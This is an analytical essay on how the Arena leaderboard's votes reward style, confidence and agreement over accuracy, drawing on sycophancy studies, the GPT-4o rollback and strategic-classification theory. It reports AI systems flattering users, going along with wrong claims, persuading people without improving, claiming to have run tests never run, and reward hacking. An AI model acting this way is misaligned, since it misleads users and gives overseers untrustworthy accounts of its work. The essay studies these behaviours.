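Arena's mix of prompts differs from what many companies need. When Singh and colleagues wrote their paper, Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents. They describe its users as disproportionately software developers and fond of puzzles and mathematics. In one published sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

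The mix of prompt languages also changes. The share of prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese ranking, and fell back to 6.2% by the following January. A 50-point gain on Chinese prompts would have added about 8 points to a model's overall score at the peak and 3 points ten months later. Developers with recent prompts can follow such changes sooner than those that rely on old public data.

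After analysing over four million image prompts, which ranged from fantasy art to logos and posters, Arena decided that a single ranking was no longer enough and added rankings by category. These show a customer who only needs logos which models make them well, and show a developer where its model is losing. Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena*, for instance, lists the model's wins, ties and losses in 12 editing categories. A developer that cares mainly about its overall rank can use such results, along with the number of prompts in each category, to find common requests that its model handles badly and work on those first.

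Liu and colleagues propose rating models through a three-player game designed to keep redundant prompts from distorting the ratings. Whether developers should get less credit for common requests depends on why people make them. If a thousand visitors send the same riddle to test whether a chatbot answers it correctly, counting every copy rewards work that helps almost nobody. Requests for help with job applications may look just as redundant, but improving the answers helps everyone who makes them.

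## Where votes diverge from accuracy and candour

Voters can judge an answer's style more easily than its accuracy, especially when they ask about something they don't know. A worse answer can win because the voter doesn't check for errors, mistakes a confident tone for knowledge, or prefers agreement and praise to a correction. Looking things up helps voters catch errors and false confidence, but it helps less against flattery, because people often want advice on questions that can't be settled that way.

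### Errors that voters do not check

How much an error lowers a model's win rate depends on how often voters notice it. Suppose 10% of one model's answers and 30% of another's contain a serious error. If voters notice an error in only one of the two answers, they choose the other. Otherwise, they are equally likely to choose either.

| Share of errors that voters notice | Win rate of the more accurate model | Its lead in Arena points |
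|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 70 |
| 50% | 55% | 35 |
| 10% | 51% | 7 |

If voters notice every error, the less accurate model falls 70 points behind, more than the 26 points between first and tenth place in November 2026. If they notice one error in ten, it falls 7 points behind, the gap between first and second place.

In July 2026, Arena published an audit of the factual claims made in its own battles. It randomly sampled battles, split the answers into single claims, and kept those that were objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web, such as "The current president of the US is 82 years old". This excluded opinions such as "The current president is doing a good job". AI agents with search tools then estimated the probability that each claim was true, and Arena adjusted these probabilities using a set of claims with verified labels.

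| | Text battles | Battles between models with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Battles sampled | about 130,000 | about 40,000 |
| Claims checked | over 1.3 million | over 700,000 |
| Battles with at least one claim | 76% | 88% |
| Average claims per answer | 5 | nearly 10 |
| Claims judged true | 87% | 89% |

If an answer makes five claims, each with an 87% chance of being true, and errors are independent, it has a 50% chance of containing at least one false claim. In practice errors probably cluster in some answers, so fewer answers are affected, but anyone who votes regularly will still see false claims often.

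Arena found that models that win more votes tend to be more accurate, but the correlation is weak, so a model's rank is a poor guide to how often it is right. Arena suggests one reason is that a long answer full of facts can look thorough and win the vote while adding errors.

Arena also calculated how scores would change if accuracy counted for more, and most of the top models lost points. This doesn't show that developers' efforts to win votes made the models less accurate, because the leaders on one measure usually do less well on another that is only weakly related to it. If the correlation were 0.3, a model two standard deviations above average with voters would on average be only 0.6 standard deviations above average in accuracy, so it would lose points when accuracy counted for more.

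The results by developer tell more.

| Developer | Scores when accuracy counts for more | Accuracy of successive models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rise or stay flat | Improved steadily |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Rise or stay flat | Grok 4 did well, Grok 4.1 much worse, and later versions better again |
| Anthropic | Fall or stay flat | Roughly level over the past year; until Opus 4.8, the most accurate Opus was 4.5, from November 2025 |
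| Google | Fall or stay flat | The Gemini 2.5 models were still its most accurate |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 falls heavily | Large improvement from Muse Spark to version 1.1, but still behind other leading developers |

Nearly every developer's models have become more popular with voters over time, but only OpenAI's have also become steadily more accurate. Developers can evidently climb the ranking without making their models more truthful. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first with voters but was less accurate than the older Gemini 2.5 models. The audit cannot show whether tuning for votes held accuracy back or whether developers focused on other things.

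Automated checking also makes errors. If 92% of a model's claims are true, but the agents reject 6% of the true claims and accept 10% of the false ones, they will report that 87% are true. Arena's adjustment should correct such errors on average, but it can't correct errors that affect some models more than others. A model that mentions obscure facts may look worse because the agents find nothing to support them. The agents may also too readily accept claims that their own underlying model would make, since Arena found in September that AI judges favour their own answers. And a mistake that many websites repeat could pass as true. Random errors matter less because they average out over a model's many claims.

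Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the company's checking "very pedantic". It gives the claim that the Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall as an example of incorrect information, but the tower has been that height since it received a new antenna in 2022. Some of the 13% of text claims that failed may be errors this small, or not errors at all, and a voter could reasonably ignore them.

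The audit also misses some kinds of dishonesty. If a coding assistant claims to have run tests that it never ran, no website can prove it wrong. The agents also can't detect an answer that is true but omits what the user most needed to hear.

Arena now has votes and fact-checks for the same battles, so it could calculate how often voters choose the answer with more false claims. In its published findings, it compares whole models instead.

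### Confidence taken for knowledge

Surge AI, a company that sells a rival form of evaluation, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one battle, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The losing answer correctly explained that they differ. The rectangular pan covers 117 square inches and the round one about 64. In another battle, the winning answer placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* at Dorothy's first sight of the Emerald City, while the losing one correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz.

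Surge AI thinks the answer about the pans won because it looked more confident. That is plausible, but voters don't give reasons, and this one may have liked something else. The 52% figure is also hard to interpret. Two people choosing between two answers at random would disagree half the time, so taken literally, the result would mean that Arena's votes are worthless. More likely, many of the battles were close, or Surge AI's reviewers were looking for different qualities. Surge AI also has a commercial reason to find fault with votes from unpaid visitors, and Arena has one to defend them.

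Training on votes could make false confidence more common. A wrong answer that a voter accepts gets the same reward as a right one, so a model can increase its reward by becoming more persuasive instead of more accurate.

Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave reading questions and programming problems to a model before and after this kind of training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They checked the answers automatically and recruited people to judge whether each one was correct. Their main measure was how often people accepted wrong answers on tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training. They concluded that the training had made the model better at convincing people but not better at the tasks.

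That result now looks doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the result. The bugs made the training unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. In a fuller version of their critique, they make clear that they do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. It remains uncertain how much models respond to that incentive in practice.

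Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, gave the same questions to ordinary models and to versions trained to be warmer. They asked each question with and without a wrong belief added, such as "I think the answer is X", to measure how many errors came from going along with the user. As the title indicates, warmth could make models less accurate and more inclined to agree. Answers in a positive tone do better on Arena, so a developer that makes its model warmer to win votes may unintentionally make it less accurate.

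### Agreement preferred to correction

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them when it should not. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for it in Arena's votes. They did the work at Meta, whose models compete on Arena. They selected 12,759 battles in which the user had made a claim, and had an AI grader assess whether the claim was valid and rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement.

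| What the grader looked for | Preferred answer did it more | No difference | Preferred answer did it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Agreeing when the user needed correcting | 10.9% | 80.3% | 8.8% |
| Challenging a user who was right | 2.2% | 91.5% | 6.3% |

Preferred answers were 8.6 percentage points more agreeable. Much of this agreement is harmless, since users are often right. But when only one of the two answers made the error, it won about 55% of the time if it wrongly agreed with the user and about 26% if it wrongly challenged them. Voters penalise only the second error, so a model that can't tell whether the user is right will win more votes by agreeing.

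The direct gain from wrongly agreeing with users is small, though. If a model did so in a fifth of its battles and its opponents did not, its overall win rate would rise by about 1 percentage point, or 7 Arena points. Even this estimate assumes that voters chose those answers because of the agreement.

How much voters favour agreement depends on the subject, the stakes and the user. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, preferred answers were 23.4 points more agreeable than rejected ones. The gap was 16.3 points when the stakes were high and 7.8 when they were low. But when users made an invalid claim and seemed open to disagreement, the gap was −3.5 points, meaning they slightly preferred the answer that challenged them more.

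The gap nearly disappeared in Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons by people in five countries, designed to study diverse values. Preferred answers were only 1.5 points more agreeable, and on invalid moral claims they were 2.3 points less agreeable. The preference for agreeable answers on Arena may therefore come partly from who votes there and what they are asked to judge.

The grader matched the majority view of three human reviewers in 92% of 299 test cases, but other AI graders often disagreed with it. The share of answers they marked as wrongly agreeing ranged from 31% to 42% on the same set. All three graders rated preferred Arena answers 9 to 10 points more agreeable, so that finding is fairly solid. The 2-point gap for wrongful agreement is less certain.

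Votes cannot show how flattery affects the people who receive it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which an online community had judged them wrong, then read an answer that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

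Participants rated the endorsing answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to ask the same source again. In the live conversations, they also became 25% surer that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement. The higher-rated answers thus left people with a poorer understanding of their own conduct. But each participant saw either an endorsing or a disapproving answer, so the experiments do not show how people would vote between the two, or how they would rate a neutral answer.

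Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, which they made by changing its standing instructions. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to flatter the user mildly or heavily, and the ordinary version had no instructions about its manner. All four scored 53 to 54% on a test of general knowledge. Naveed and Fain then measured how often each version's final answer was right after messages that repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions and rated that version on five-point scales.

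| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect rating compared with the accuracy-first version | Satisfaction compared with the accuracy-first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Heavily flattering | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People liked the accuracy-first version of the model least, but they liked the flattering versions no better than the ordinary one. The conversations were about matters of opinion, so people were not knowingly choosing wrong facts over right ones. The instruction to put accuracy first may also have made the model colder, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of tone.

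*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) also found that people did not want extra flattery. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before each decision they stated which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. For a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, the difference was 59 points. People found this version less useful and less enjoyable.

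Even the ordinary chatbot's one-sided advice drew the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made those choices slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the advice would push people further apart.

The two experiments that included an ordinary model suggest that people are content with about as much agreement as today's assistants offer. A developer would gain few votes by adding flattery but might lose some by removing it, especially if the model also became blunter. If Arena's voters are similar, the ranking gives developers more reason to keep flattery at its present level than to increase it.

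Flattery also has sources other than votes. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three small open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues attributed more of the sycophancy to the earlier stages, when models learn from large text collections and example conversations. Votes may still contribute at those stages, because a developer can use winning answers from Arena battles as the examples. Proprietary models may also respond differently to preference training.

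### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a flattering model began with user feedback, not a leaderboard. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

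OpenAI had added a reward to the model's training based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, none of which tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, early use and further feedback had made the sycophancy clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

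The episode shows that a model can do well in a trial with real users and still have a serious fault. It is not evidence that the leaderboard made GPT-4o more flattering, because Arena's votes play no part in OpenAI's account. Still, a developer that picks its most popular variant in private testing runs a similar risk of missing a fault. Arena may be less likely to reveal one, because its users usually judge a few anonymous answers, whereas ChatGPT's users can keep returning to the same model.

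### Usefulness and honesty in the rankings

Arena defends votes by pointing out that a ranking based only on accuracy would have a worse flaw, since a model could avoid errors by making no claims. It compares a highly informative answer that is 90% true with one that is 100% true but says very little. Most people would choose the more informative answer unless the stakes were extremely high.

Voters can also judge things that a fact-checker can't, such as whether an explanation made sense to them or whether a letter suits the person who will send it. Even Singh and colleagues, when presenting their criticism of Arena, said that large-scale user evaluation can provide a valuable signal if done right.

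Naveed and Fain's second study supports part of this defence. They had 198 people write two emails and revise them with feedback from one of the four versions of the model. The version that best defended correct answers did not lead to noticeably better emails. For a task like this, accuracy under pressure seems to matter less than other qualities, many of which the writer can judge. The defence is much weaker when people ask a question because they do not know the answer.

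There is little direct evidence on whether highly ranked models are more honest. Arena's audit covers factual accuracy but not flattery. In another part of their study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with 3,298 messages designed to draw out wrongful agreement. The rate of wrongful agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models, with some Claude models near the bottom. Adding a short profile of the user before each message raised the rate by 21.4 percentage points for GPT-4o mini but by only 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6.

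Both models have ranked high on Arena. GPT-4o mini shared sixth place in August 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 was seventh in November 2026. A model can apparently win votes whether or not it is easily drawn into flattery, though two models from different years are too little evidence to tell which kind does so more often. Comparing all 14 models' rates with their Arena scores would be a start, but with so few models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.53 could be clearly distinguished from chance.

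## When a score rewards improvement and when it rewards gaming

A developer has limited staff, data and computing power, which it can use to make a model's answers more accurate or more appealing. If appeal raises the score faster, a developer that cares about its rank has reason to choose appeal. Researchers study such choices in *strategic classification*, the theory of scoring rules whose subjects know the rule and change themselves to score better. They developed it mostly for decisions about people, such as school admissions and hiring, but it also helps explain when a leaderboard rewards improvement and when it rewards gaming, which raises the score without raising the quality the score is meant to measure.

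### Choosing a rule with the response in mind

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children whose parents own many books tend to do better at school. A school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will do well. But parents who know this can buy books that nobody reads.

The paper treats this as a game with two moves. First the evaluator publishes a rule f, which accepts an applicant (f = 1) or rejects them (f = −1). An applicant with features x then changes them to the features y that give the best result after costs:

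Δ(x) = argmax over y of [f(y) − c(x, y)]

Here c(x, y) is the cost of changing from x to y, and "argmax" means the y that makes the expression in brackets largest. An applicant gains 2 by being accepted instead of rejected, so a rejected applicant changes only if the cost is less than 2. The evaluator knows this and should choose the rule that will be most accurate after applicants respond, which may not be the one that best fits past data.

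For example, suppose children from homes with more than 50 books do well, and a book costs 0.04. If the school accepts everyone with more than 50 books, nearly every family can afford to buy enough to get in. If it requires 100, only families that already have more than 50 will think the rest are worth buying. The school then admits the children who will do well, but many of their parents had to buy useless books.

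Hardt and colleagues show how to efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple form like this one, and prove that the problem is computationally intractable for some other costs. They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming.

In this game, the right decision depends on the applicant's original features, so every change counts as gaming. That is reasonable when the change is adding unread books. But when a developer trains its model to make fewer mistakes, the model improves, and a good ranking should reward that.

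### Which kinds of effort a score can induce

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, allow for both possibilities by separating what the subject does from what the evaluator sees. The subject divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions, some of which are improvement and some gaming. The evaluator sees only the features that result:

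F_i = f_i(α_1i x_1 + α_2i x_2 + … + α_mi x_m)

In this formula, x_j is the effort spent on action j, and α_ji is how much each unit of that effort contributes to feature i. The function f_i always increases, either at a constant rate or with diminishing returns. The evaluator computes a score from the features, and the subject chooses the efforts that maximize it.

A simple leaderboard works the same way. One unit of a developer's effort adds either 2 points of accuracy or 5 points of polish, meaning length, formatting and tone. Voters give each point of accuracy a weight of 1.0 and each point of polish a weight of 0.5. A unit of effort therefore adds 2 × 1.0 = 2 to the score if it goes into accuracy and 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 if it goes into polish, so the developer puts all its effort into polish. Voters value a point of accuracy twice as much, but the same effort produces 2.5 times as many points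 of polish.

If the weight on polish falls to 0.3, polish returns only 1.5 and all the effort goes into accuracy. Effort shifts at a weight of 0.4, where both return 2. Raising the weight on accuracy above 1.25 would have the same effect, and helping voters notice errors might do that.

The developer shifts its effort all at once in this example because returns are constant. With diminishing returns, it divides its effort. The right-hand column of the table assumes that gains grow with the square root of effort.

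| Weight on polish | Effort on accuracy, constant returns | Effort on accuracy, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 39% |
| 0.4 | any share | 50% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 94% |

Changing the weights is easy if the evaluator can see accuracy and polish separately, but a vote combines them. Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition shows why this matters. They consider rules under which raising a feature never lowers the score. If the subject can replace one unit of the desired effort with less than one unit of other effort, without lowering any visible feature, no such rule can induce the desired effort. The subject would make the swap and spend the savings on raising its score further. If no such swap exists, some rule will work. Formally, for a desired action j, they calculate

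κ_j = the smallest y_1 + … + y_m for which α_1i y_1 + … + α_mi y_m ≥ α_ji for every feature i

where no y can be negative. A rule can induce a subject to put all its effort into action j if κ_j = 1, but not if κ_j is less than 1.

If votes are the only visible feature, a unit of accuracy work adds 2 votes and a unit of polish adds 2.5. The developer can get the same votes by replacing each unit of accuracy work with 0.8 units of polish, so κ for accuracy is 0.8. On any leaderboard where more votes mean a higher score, a unit of polish raises the score more than a unit of accuracy work.

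Measuring accuracy separately and counting it in the score could make accuracy work more rewarding than polish. If the leaderboard added 0.3 to the score for each point of measured accuracy, accuracy work would return 2.6, while polish would still return 2.5.

The leaderboard could instead measure polish and subtract 0.2 for each point of polish, so that polish returns 1.5. Style control works roughly like this. Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof does not rule out this penalty, because the penalty lowers the score when a feature rises.

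They also prove that if any rule of the kind they consider can produce a given division of effort, a weighted sum of the features can too. A more complicated formula therefore doesn't help an evaluator who wants a particular division of effort. If no weights produce that division, the evaluator needs different features.

Combining two measures in a score can reward real effort even if each is easy to game. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, a unit of studying adds 2 points to both a student's test and homework scores, while a unit of cheating adds 3 to the test alone and a unit of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. If the teacher counts only one score, dishonesty raises the grade more than studying does. If both count equally, studying raises the grade by 2 points, and cheating or copying raises it by only 1.5. Combining votes with a fixed test could help a leaderboard in the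 same way, provided that tricks for winning votes do not also raise test scores.

Counting more features can also make things worse. Suppose each unit of effort spent on accuracy adds 3 points to how correct answers seem, each unit spent on clarity adds 3 to how clear they seem, and each unit spent on a confident tone adds 2 to both. A leaderboard can get developers to work on accuracy by counting only how correct answers seem, or on clarity by counting only how clear they seem. It cannot get them to work on both at once, because splitting one unit of effort equally between accuracy and clarity adds 1.5 to each feature, and a confident tone achieves the same with less effort, three quarters of a unit.

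### A quality that nobody measures

Some qualities don't affect votes at all. One could be consistency, meaning whether a model gives the same answer to the same question on different days. A voter who sees each model's answer once cannot judge this. The next table adds consistency to the example and assumes that a point of it is worth as much to users as a point of accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Polish | Consistency |
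|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained per unit of effort | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Return in votes (weights 1.0, 0.5 and 0) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Return with a weight of 0.3 on polish | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Value to users (1.0, 0.3 and 1.0 per point) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Improving consistency would help users most, but it doesn't raise the score under either set of weights. Reducing the weight on polish only shifts developers' effort to accuracy.

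Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove that AI systems trained on a reward put too little effort into qualities the evaluation doesn't measure. They acknowledge that this is a case of a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that people shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In Wang and Huang's model, the system gives weight λ to the evaluation and 1 − λ to the true goal. A measured quality with reward weight r and true value w therefore has an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w. An unmeasured quality has an effective weight of only (1 − λ)w, which is less than its true value.

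The same formula can describe a developer that cares about both its rank and its users. With the figures in the table and the original vote weights, the developer works on consistency only if λ is below 0.5. When λ is 0.8, consistency returns 0.8, accuracy returns 2 and polish returns 2.3. Paying customers can lower λ, because they may leave if a model keeps changing its answers.

Wang and Huang assume that work on one quality does nothing for the others, which is often too pessimistic. A model trained to guess less may become both more accurate and more consistent, and cutting the score's weight on polish would then improve consistency too. Evaluators should worry most about neglected qualities that don't improve along with anything they measure.

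An evaluator that finds a way to measure such a quality still has to decide how much it should count. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, calculate the best weights for a benchmark when developers dislike risk. For a single quality, the best weight is

v = w × x / (x + r × s)

where w is its value to society, x is how readily effort improves it, s is the noise in the results, and r is the developer's dislike of risk. Without noise, the weight should equal the value. If r × s is as large as x, it should be half the value, because a noisy score makes investment riskier for the developer, and the calculation counts that risk as a cost. A consistency test that repeats only a few questions should therefore count for less than consistency is worth.

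Haupt and colleagues also estimated the cheapest way to improve a 4-billion-parameter model on each question in a collection of standard tests. Supervised fine-tuning was cheapest for half the questions, reinforcement learning for a third, and more of the initial training for only 14%. A score that counts all questions equally may therefore steer developers towards whatever fine-tuning can improve.

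### Does formatting cause usefulness?

The example assumes that a point of polish is worth 0.3 to users. On a real leaderboard, nobody knows this figure, and it can't be worked out from past votes. An evaluator needs to know how a developer's formatting changes causally affect an answer's usefulness.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define gaming and improvement in these terms. If Y is the quality the evaluator cares about, the improvement that a rule f produces is

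I(f) = average Y after subjects respond to f − average Y before

A rule rewards improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. For example, a software company might favour applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The rule will raise applicants' skill if contributing makes people better programmers. But if skilled programmers simply contribute more, and learn nothing by it, applicants will add contributions to their CVs without becoming more skilled. Data on past applicants may look the same in both cases.

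Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who could always find a rule that rewards improvement could also work out which way causes run. If two variables, A and B, have a direct causal link and subjects can freely change only A, a rule that improves B exists only when A is a cause of B, so if there is no such rule, B is a cause of A. Repeating this test for every linked pair reveals the direction of every link, which observational data alone generally cannot do. The proof assumes that subjects can always raise an effect, on average, by changing its cause in the right way. Miller and colleagues say that their result doesn't make good rules impossible, since experiments can supply the missing causal knowledge.

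The same two possibilities exist for formatting. A developer that adds headings has improved its model if they help readers find what they need. But if stronger models merely happen to use more headings, adding them only makes a weak model look stronger. Determining which is true takes two experiments. In the first, voters compare versions of the same answer that differ only in formatting. In the second, people use one of the versions for a real task, such as assembling a shelf, and researchers record their time and number of mistakes.

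| Does formatting win votes? | Does it help people use the answer? | What adding it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Improvement that votes reward |
| Yes | No | Gaming |
| No | Yes | Improvement that votes do not reward |

Randomised trials of the kind LMSYS planned in 2024 could answer the first question. The second needs a measure other than votes.

Researchers already have ways to make the matched versions. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model instructed to improve one attribute of an answer and keep everything else the same. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) treats headings, bold phrases and list markers as having a value measured in reward, and deletes them from answers. Such edits show how much formatting affects a reward model's score, which is different from how much readers value it.

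A link between formatting and usefulness can also weaken when developers train on it. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), researchers trained a model using a reward model that had learned from English-language preferences, which favoured longer answers. The trained model's answers became far longer than those the reward model had learned from, with many more headings and other formatting. The researchers note that how useful such answers are depends on what the user already knows. A beginner may need extra explanation that an expert has to read past.

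Rewarding a feature can encourage improvement even if the feature doesn't cause quality. Miller and colleagues show that this happens when changing the feature together with a real cause of quality takes less effort than changing the feature alone. A developer that wants longer answers might train its model to write out its reasoning, which can also correct mistakes. But padding usually takes less effort, so rewarding length is a poor way to get better reasoning.

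### What to test when developers know more

An evaluator may not know which tasks matter. Developers often know more, because they have private tests and see how customers use their models. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how an evaluator can get developers to use this knowledge. It proves that if the evaluator doesn't know all the tasks that matter, no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best result for users, because a developer can concentrate on that set.

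One remedy for gaming is to keep the tasks private and draw one at random after the developer has finished its model. The developer then trains for whatever it thinks might come up, including tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

In the earlier example, an evaluator might have tests for accuracy and polish but none for consistency. If it announces that it will pick one of the two tests at random with equal chances, work on accuracy returns 1 on average, polish 2.5 and consistency 0, so the developer works on polish. If it keeps its tests secret, the developer might guess that the chance of being tested is 40% for accuracy, 20% for polish and 40% for consistency. The expected returns are then 0.8, 1.0 and 1.6, so the developer works on consistency, even though the evaluator has no test for it.

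This works only while the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to users is at most 4B × TV. B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task. TV is the total variation distance between the developer's beliefs and the tasks' real importance, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they have nothing in common. The loss can never exceed B, so the guarantee is useful only when TV is below 0.25, which requires the developer's beliefs to be fairly accurate.

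Secrecy also becomes less effective over time. Both Hardt and colleagues and Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that it is a lasting solution, because people can learn about a secret rule from the decisions it produces. Truong and colleagues calculate how fast this could happen if the developer starts with correct beliefs and sees the tasks after each round. Once the developer has seen m of N tasks, the loss is at most 4B × m / (m + N). With 400 tasks and ten revealed per round, this guarantee becomes useless after 13 rounds. Revealing one per round would make the guarantee last ten times as long, but the scores would be about three times as noisy.

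The evaluator can counteract this by finding out what its tests miss, for example from users' reports of failures, and adding tasks there. Truong and colleagues simulated this with questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and an evaluator that was aware of only four of eight skills. The loss to users kept growing over 200 rounds when the evaluator made no corrections, but rose at first and then fell when it did. An evaluator that knows less than developers should therefore keep its tests private, reveal only as many as it needs for a usable score, and keep looking for gaps. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private tests are harder for outsiders to check.

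Keeping tests private doesn't always make scores reflect user satisfaction better. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of developers, evaluators and users in which language models made the strategic decisions. Moving from public to private tests brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few, depending on which abilities the private tests weighted more heavily.

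Arena already does some of what Truong and colleagues recommend, since nobody publishes its prompts in advance. But developers can learn the usual mix of prompts from those their models receive, and that mix depends on who visits the site. If few visitors ask for help with long contracts, that task will remain underrepresented however many votes Arena collects.

### Voters set the weights, and developers compete

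The theory assumes that an evaluator chooses the weights, which fits leaderboards poorly because on Arena the weights come from voters. A weight of 0.5 on polish would be an average over millions of votes from people with different tastes and requests. Arena can adjust the result afterwards, or change who votes and what they see, but it cannot choose how much voters care about polish.

Developers don't know the exact weights either. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach to subjects who are unsure of the rule or of what causes what. Uncertainty doesn't necessarily discourage gaming. A developer that thinks the weight on polish is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6 expects a return of 2.25 from polish and still prefers it to accuracy.

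Kleinberg and Raghavan also analyse a single subject, or a group with identical abilities. If one developer gains 5 points of polish per unit of effort and another gains 3, a weight of 0.5 leads the first to work on polish and the second on accuracy, so one set of weights may not suit both.

*Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) describes a 2021 extension of the model to many rounds, in which improvements carry over to later rounds but gaming does not. This lets an evaluator induce more kinds of desirable effort. Leaderboards probably benefit less, because a developer can reuse what it has learned about voters' tastes when building its next model.

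Competition changes the incentives further. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Incentives* that one model can rise in a ranking only if another falls, and that the designer does not control what a high rank is worth. On a leaderboard, the return on coding work can depend on how far behind a developer is, whereas with fixed weights it would be the same however good a rival's model was at coding.

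*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examined Arena's category scores from March 2024 to September 2026 and found that new models tended to improve most in the categories where their developer had been furthest behind its best rival. A 10-point larger gap went with 4.8 points more improvement. Some of this could be noise, because a score that is low by chance makes both the gap and the later improvement look larger, but the researchers' checks suggest that noise does not explain all of it. Developers may have been responding to their rivals, or their weakest categories may have been the easiest to improve.

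## What happens when developers compete for rank

A model can rise in rank only if another falls, so how much effort a higher score is worth to a developer depends on what its rivals do. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen and colleagues treat this as a game between developers and show that it may have no stable outcome. They also show that an evaluator could make the game stable by training all models on the same data before scoring them, though this would be difficult on Arena.

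### A game with no stable outcome

In this game, each model has a latent quality θ, which the developers know and the evaluator does not. Developers can also put effort e into preparing for the benchmark, for example by training on questions in the same format. This raises the score, v(θ, e), but not the latent quality. Each developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of its effort:

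U = R_rank − c(e)

The evaluator first announces how it will test the models, and then the developers all choose their efforts simultaneously. The evaluator wants the ranking to follow latent quality but cannot change the rewards for rank.

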